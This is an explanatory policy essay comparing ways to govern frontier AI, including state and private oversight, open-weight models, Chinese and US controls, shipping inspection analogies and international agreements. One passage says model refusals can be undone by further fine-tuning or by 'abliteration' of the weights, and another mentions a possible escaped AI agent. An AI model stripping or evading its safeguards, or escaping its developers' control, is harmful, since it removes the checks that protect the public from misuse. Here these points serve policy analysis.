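The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the proposal closest to one strong authority. It would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause advanced AI development, and outlaw superintelligent AI along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the ban would reach systems already in use.

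A department like this could hold every American developer to one rule, so a shared pause would no longer depend on the companies trusting one another. But if officials defined a "precursor" badly, they could ban harmless systems and miss a dangerous one, and there would be no second regulator to catch the mistake.

### Private overseers with a state licence

California is also trying an approach between state inspection and industry self-regulation. In the full version, the state sets safety goals and licenses several private bodies to oversee developers. Each developer hires one, and the state withdraws the licence of any overseer that does its job badly. Private bodies can pay engineers more than a government can, and several can try different methods at once.

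SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, is a much milder version. From January 2027 it will set up "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models. These organizations must have expertise, use sound methods and be independent of the companies they assess. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, calls the framework voluntary. A version that the state Senate passed in January 2026 would have involved a new AI standards and safety commission, but the final law puts an existing agency in charge. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

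The main objection to private overseers is that developers would choose the most lenient one. Suppose three overseers use the pathogen test. The first lets a model double a beginner's chance of success, the second allows three times and the third four. A developer with a model at 3.5 would hire the third. If other developers did the same, the stricter overseers would have to relax their limits or lose their clients. The rule that applies in practice is then close to

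R = min(r_j),

where r_j is now the strictness of overseer j. A developer that serves the whole country cannot choose which state's law to obey, so several state laws can pull the standard up. It can choose its overseer, so several overseers can pull it down.

Reputation may limit this. Hospitals and insurers might not trust a certificate from an overseer known to be lenient, and an overseer could lose its business after one disaster. But customers can't easily tell a strict safety assessment from a lenient one, and a disaster may come years after the overseer collects its fees. A state could instead assign overseers at random and pay them from a common fund, as the researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. It could also refuse to license any overseer that allows the risk to more than triple, but then it would have to write a safety standard itself, the hard job that private overseers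 were supposed to take over.

The objection may matter sooner in Illinois than in California. California's scheme is voluntary, but from 2028 Illinois's SB 315 will require developers to hire an auditor, and they will have a reason to prefer a lenient one.

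## Developers that no single authority covers

California and New York can both regulate OpenAI because it sells to people in both states. A company in Beijing that posts its model online for anyone to download doesn't have to sell anything in either state. If that model can help someone make a biological weapon, Californians are in danger even if every developer in California obeys SB 53.

A levee can end where the ground rises above the flood, but a shared AI standard has to cover every developer, in any country, whose models are capable of the harm in question. A national authority covers only some of those developers.

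### How far behind the open models are

Many of the developers outside American and European control release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far these models trail the leaders by finding when a closed model on public sale first reached each one's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The real gaps may be larger, because companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

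The gap also depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Despite that lag, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on a widely used web browser in a controlled test described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

A rule that binds only the developers of the leading closed models therefore gains perhaps three to seven months before anyone can download a similar model. Unless software firms use that time to repair flaws and DNA suppliers use it to improve their screening, the rule mostly postpones the danger.

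### Why a release is hard to correct

A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter within hours, close a customer's account or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, other people have copies on their own machines, and releasing a safer version doesn't replace those copies. The licence may forbid misuse, but that is unlikely to deter someone who is making a weapon.

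Users can also remove the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little more training can undo this. Abliteration, another method, changes the weights directly so that the model stops refusing. Testers therefore need to find out before release what the model could do without its safeguards. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, although this is difficult for a skill like hacking, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

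Running the largest models takes a lot of hardware, which allows some control over who can run them. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill about two terabytes of memory, some sixty times what a good laptop has. Most people would have to rent computers from a cloud company, which can refuse to serve them. But a government or a rich criminal group could buy its own computers, and smaller models often catch up later.

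### The case for openness

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long campaigned for open software, argues for open models in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Its examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. Open models are also cheaper. In September, the best open model scored three points below the best closed one at 60 per cent of the price.

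Openness also helps safety in some ways. Researchers can study an open model without asking its developer for access. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to anyone else. And if only a handful of companies control the best models, they gain a lot of power over everyone who depends on them.

These are good reasons to leave most open models alone. A cassava model can't help anyone build a weapon, so a rule for frontier models doesn't need to cover it. The hard cases are the few open models near the frontier. Releasing one helps thousands of honest researchers, but the developer can't take it back from a dangerous person who has downloaded it.

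### What China requires

China's main rules on generative AI have applied since August 2023. A company that offers a service capable of influencing public opinion to people in mainland China must assess its security and register its algorithm. Much of this process is about political content. The rules don't cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so they are a poor check on the models people abroad download.

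In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. The commitments included setting up safety teams and testing their models. The Chinese company Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had signed the Seoul commitments earlier that year, but it was not among the twelve companies that had published a safety framework by late 2025.

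Chinese courts may add some pressure. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor* that the Supreme People's Court has taken a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so a victim has to show both harm and fault by the provider. According to the official commentary, developers should take more care as their systems become more autonomous.

The government wants to go further. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could cover training and internal testing, which European law may not cover. For people outside China, it matters most whether the standards would also apply before a company publishes a model's weights.

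The export controls that China proposed in October show how differently the government treats private transfers and open releases. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft restricts the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California's law;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
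- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all pass the second test. But the controls don't cover technology that is already public, so they apply to ERNIE, which is closed, but not to the open versions of Kimi and Qwen.

New open-source releases would get automatic licences, which the commerce ministry expects to grant more or less on filing, according to 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. A Chinese company would generally need an export licence to install a restricted, unpublished model on a foreign customer's computers, but it could expect a licence almost automatically if it released the same model as open source. This makes sense if the aim is to keep control of valuable technology while encouraging open research, but it does little to keep a dangerous model away from criminals.

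The policy could change. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models in July. Draft export rules would also ban the export of technology for AI that writes and alters malicious code, partly to prevent misuse.

### Markets and chips

A government can influence foreign developers without ruling them, for example by setting conditions for selling in its market. The EU does this by applying the AI Act to every developer that offers a model there.

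Suppose a developer would have to spend €50 million a year to meet Europe's rules. If it earns €400 million in profit there, it will comply. If it earns only €10 million there and gives its model's weights away, it will probably leave, and Europeans will still be able to download the model. Regulators could still put pressure on the European cloud companies and app makers that use the model. That would affect most businesses but not someone running a copy in secret.

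The United States also restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Very few companies can make these chips, so they are much easier to control than software. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. AsiaOne credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around the controls.

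The controls have slowed Chinese developers, but a lag of 93 days is short for a country with a seventh of America's new computing power. The controls also don't make developers more careful. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han found some evidence that people who had fallen behind took more risks. A government could instead offer chips to foreign developers that accept inspection, though the offer would lose its value as China's own chips improved.

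### How ports inspect foreign ships

Shipping has dealt with a similar problem for decades. A ship's main regulator is its flag state, the country where the owner registered it. Many owners choose a flag with low fees and few inspectors. In 1978 the tanker *Amoco Cadiz*, which sailed under the Liberian flag, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, fourteen European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, an agreement to inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results.

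A ship's age, type, flag and record determine how often inspectors board it. They generally board high-risk ships about every six months and the lowest-risk ones every two or three years. If inspectors find a serious defect, the port detains the ship until the owner repairs it, and the owner loses money every day. Ships with repeated violations can be banned from every port in the region. Inspectors are no more lenient with a ship whose flag state never joined the relevant safety treaty, so an owner gains little in these ports by registering a ship in such a state.

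In recent years, the members have carried out roughly 17,000 inspections a year and detained the ship in about 3 to 4 per cent of them, or some 500 to 700 times a year. Inspectors visit risky ships more often, so the rate overstates the share of the whole fleet that is bad enough to detain. A fall in the rate can mean that ships have improved or that inspectors have become more lenient.

Port inspections have known gaps. An owner can move a bad ship to a region with weaker inspections. Inspectors have only a few hours on board, and ports that compete for trade have a reason not to be too strict. A port also can't inspect ships that never call there. Many of the old tankers that carry Russian oil, for example, pass through the Danish straits without calling at a Danish port. Denmark has little legal power to stop them, though a spill could ruin its beaches.

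Governments agree on shipping standards through a UN agency, the International Maritime Organization, but no world authority inspects the ships. Ports inspect and punish much of the time, and the owners pay. AI has no agreed standard for governments to enforce in this way. A model that a company sells as an online service resembles a ship that calls at a port, because a government can threaten to keep it out. An open-weight model is more like the tankers in the straits.

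### Mutual inspection

The United States and China could also inspect each other's developers, but such inspections would last only while both governments wanted them. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 visits a year to the other's nuclear sites. The visits stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

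Counting warheads is also easier than checking AI. A large data centre is hard to hide, but from the outside nobody can see whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. An inspector who looked inside might learn trade secrets. Open-weight models are easier to check, because each country can already test the other's.

In September 2026 the two governments took a first step by setting up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne. This is much less than inspection, but warnings about accidents might stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack.

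### The Paris Call and the United Nations

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of an international declaration on AI safety. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), the signatories promised to build a common framework for testing frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate". On open weights, they only acknowledged that people can remove safeguards and that the risk needs attention, and said they wanted to keep the benefits of openness.

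The Dutch version of the Paris Call lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. Neither count includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. The declaration sets no common limit on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked force.

Moonshot AI and Amazon, which make the best Chinese and American open-weight models, did not sign the agreement. The signatories include Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already made many similar promises. The shared testing methods could still help outsiders, since a developer or government that refused to sign can adopt a good published test later.

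Two weeks after the meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the world to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN has already created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, but neither can inspect a developer. A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty, but it might be enough for governments to agree on what counts as a serious incident.

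Others have proposed a permanent agency. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested one like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect the most powerful AI systems and require audits. But nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and easy to detect, whereas anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another in minutes.

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues proposed a different agency in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each country regulated its developers properly. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries and would restrict chip sales to those countries. This would use access to markets and chips to press countries to meet a common standard, but it would work only if members controlled enough of both. It would probably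 fail if either the United States or China stayed out.

### What centralising would gain and risk

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) is the fullest comparison of one global body with many smaller ones. It examines how governments had organised their work on trade, environmental protection and other shared problems.

A central body has two fairly clear advantages. It has more political power. For example, countries drafting environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization rules. It also saves money, because governments need fewer experts and attend fewer meetings, which matters most to poor countries. Separate bodies can also work against each other. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of certain refrigerant gases that turned out to heat the climate, and governments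 took decades to correct this.

Large agreements, however, are slow to negotiate. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38 per cent cut. At the current pace of AI development, rules that took 91 months to write would be out of date by the time they applied.

Cihon and colleagues also describe a trade-off between how many countries join an agreement and how much it demands. In a hypothetical example for AI, ten developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. A strict agreement cuts a member's risk to 1 per cent and a loose one to 2 per cent.

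| Agreement | Chance of at least one disaster in the year |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Strict, six developers join | 23% |
| Loose, all ten join | 18% |
| Strict, eight developers join | 17% |

The strict agreement is better only if enough developers accept it. The case for including every developer is stronger for deliberate misuse, which is closer to the weakest-link rule.

Countries can also choose the forum that suits them. Cihon and colleagues thought this could help or hurt. Campaigners for a ban on landmines made no progress in one forum, so they moved to another and got their treaty. But a powerful state can also move an issue to a body that will do nothing about it. China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, and its commerce ministry says technology exports for cooperation between members will get extra help. If rival groups of countries each build their own body, a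 developer may be able to choose the most lenient one.

Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, accepts most of these trade-offs but is less sure that smaller bodies adapt better. Smaller bodies can respond faster to local needs, but a central body with the staff and its members' agreement might push through more thorough reforms. He also treats strict monitoring and enforcement as a separate question from centralisation. That fits the evidence from shipping, where governments agree on the standards centrally and each port enforces them.

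Cihon and colleagues expected AI governance to stay fragmented for a while and suggested watching whether the separate bodies filled the gaps on their own. Six years later, they have filled some: the Paris Call builds on an existing network of government testing bodies, and the American and Chinese governments have a channel for incidents. But none of these arrangements sets a limit that an open-weight developer must meet before publishing a model.

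A global authority strong enough to close that gap would itself be dangerous. To enforce a limit everywhere, it would need to inspect data centres in every country and stop people from running forbidden models. A government that gained control of it could exempt its own projects and hold back everyone else's. One body would also be cheaper for large companies to lobby than twenty, although Cihon and colleagues point out that only powerful interests can afford to send people to all twenty.

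Cihon and colleagues worried most about locking in a bad design, which they thought could be worse than fragmentation. The Mississippi River Commission locked in a bad design with its levees-only policy. If a world authority chose the wrong test for dangerous models, no country might be left using a better one.

They suggested including ways to change course, such as regular renegotiation or powers that expire unless members renew them. An expiry date would make a bad authority easier to remove, but it would also give the United States or China a chance to threaten to leave at each renewal.
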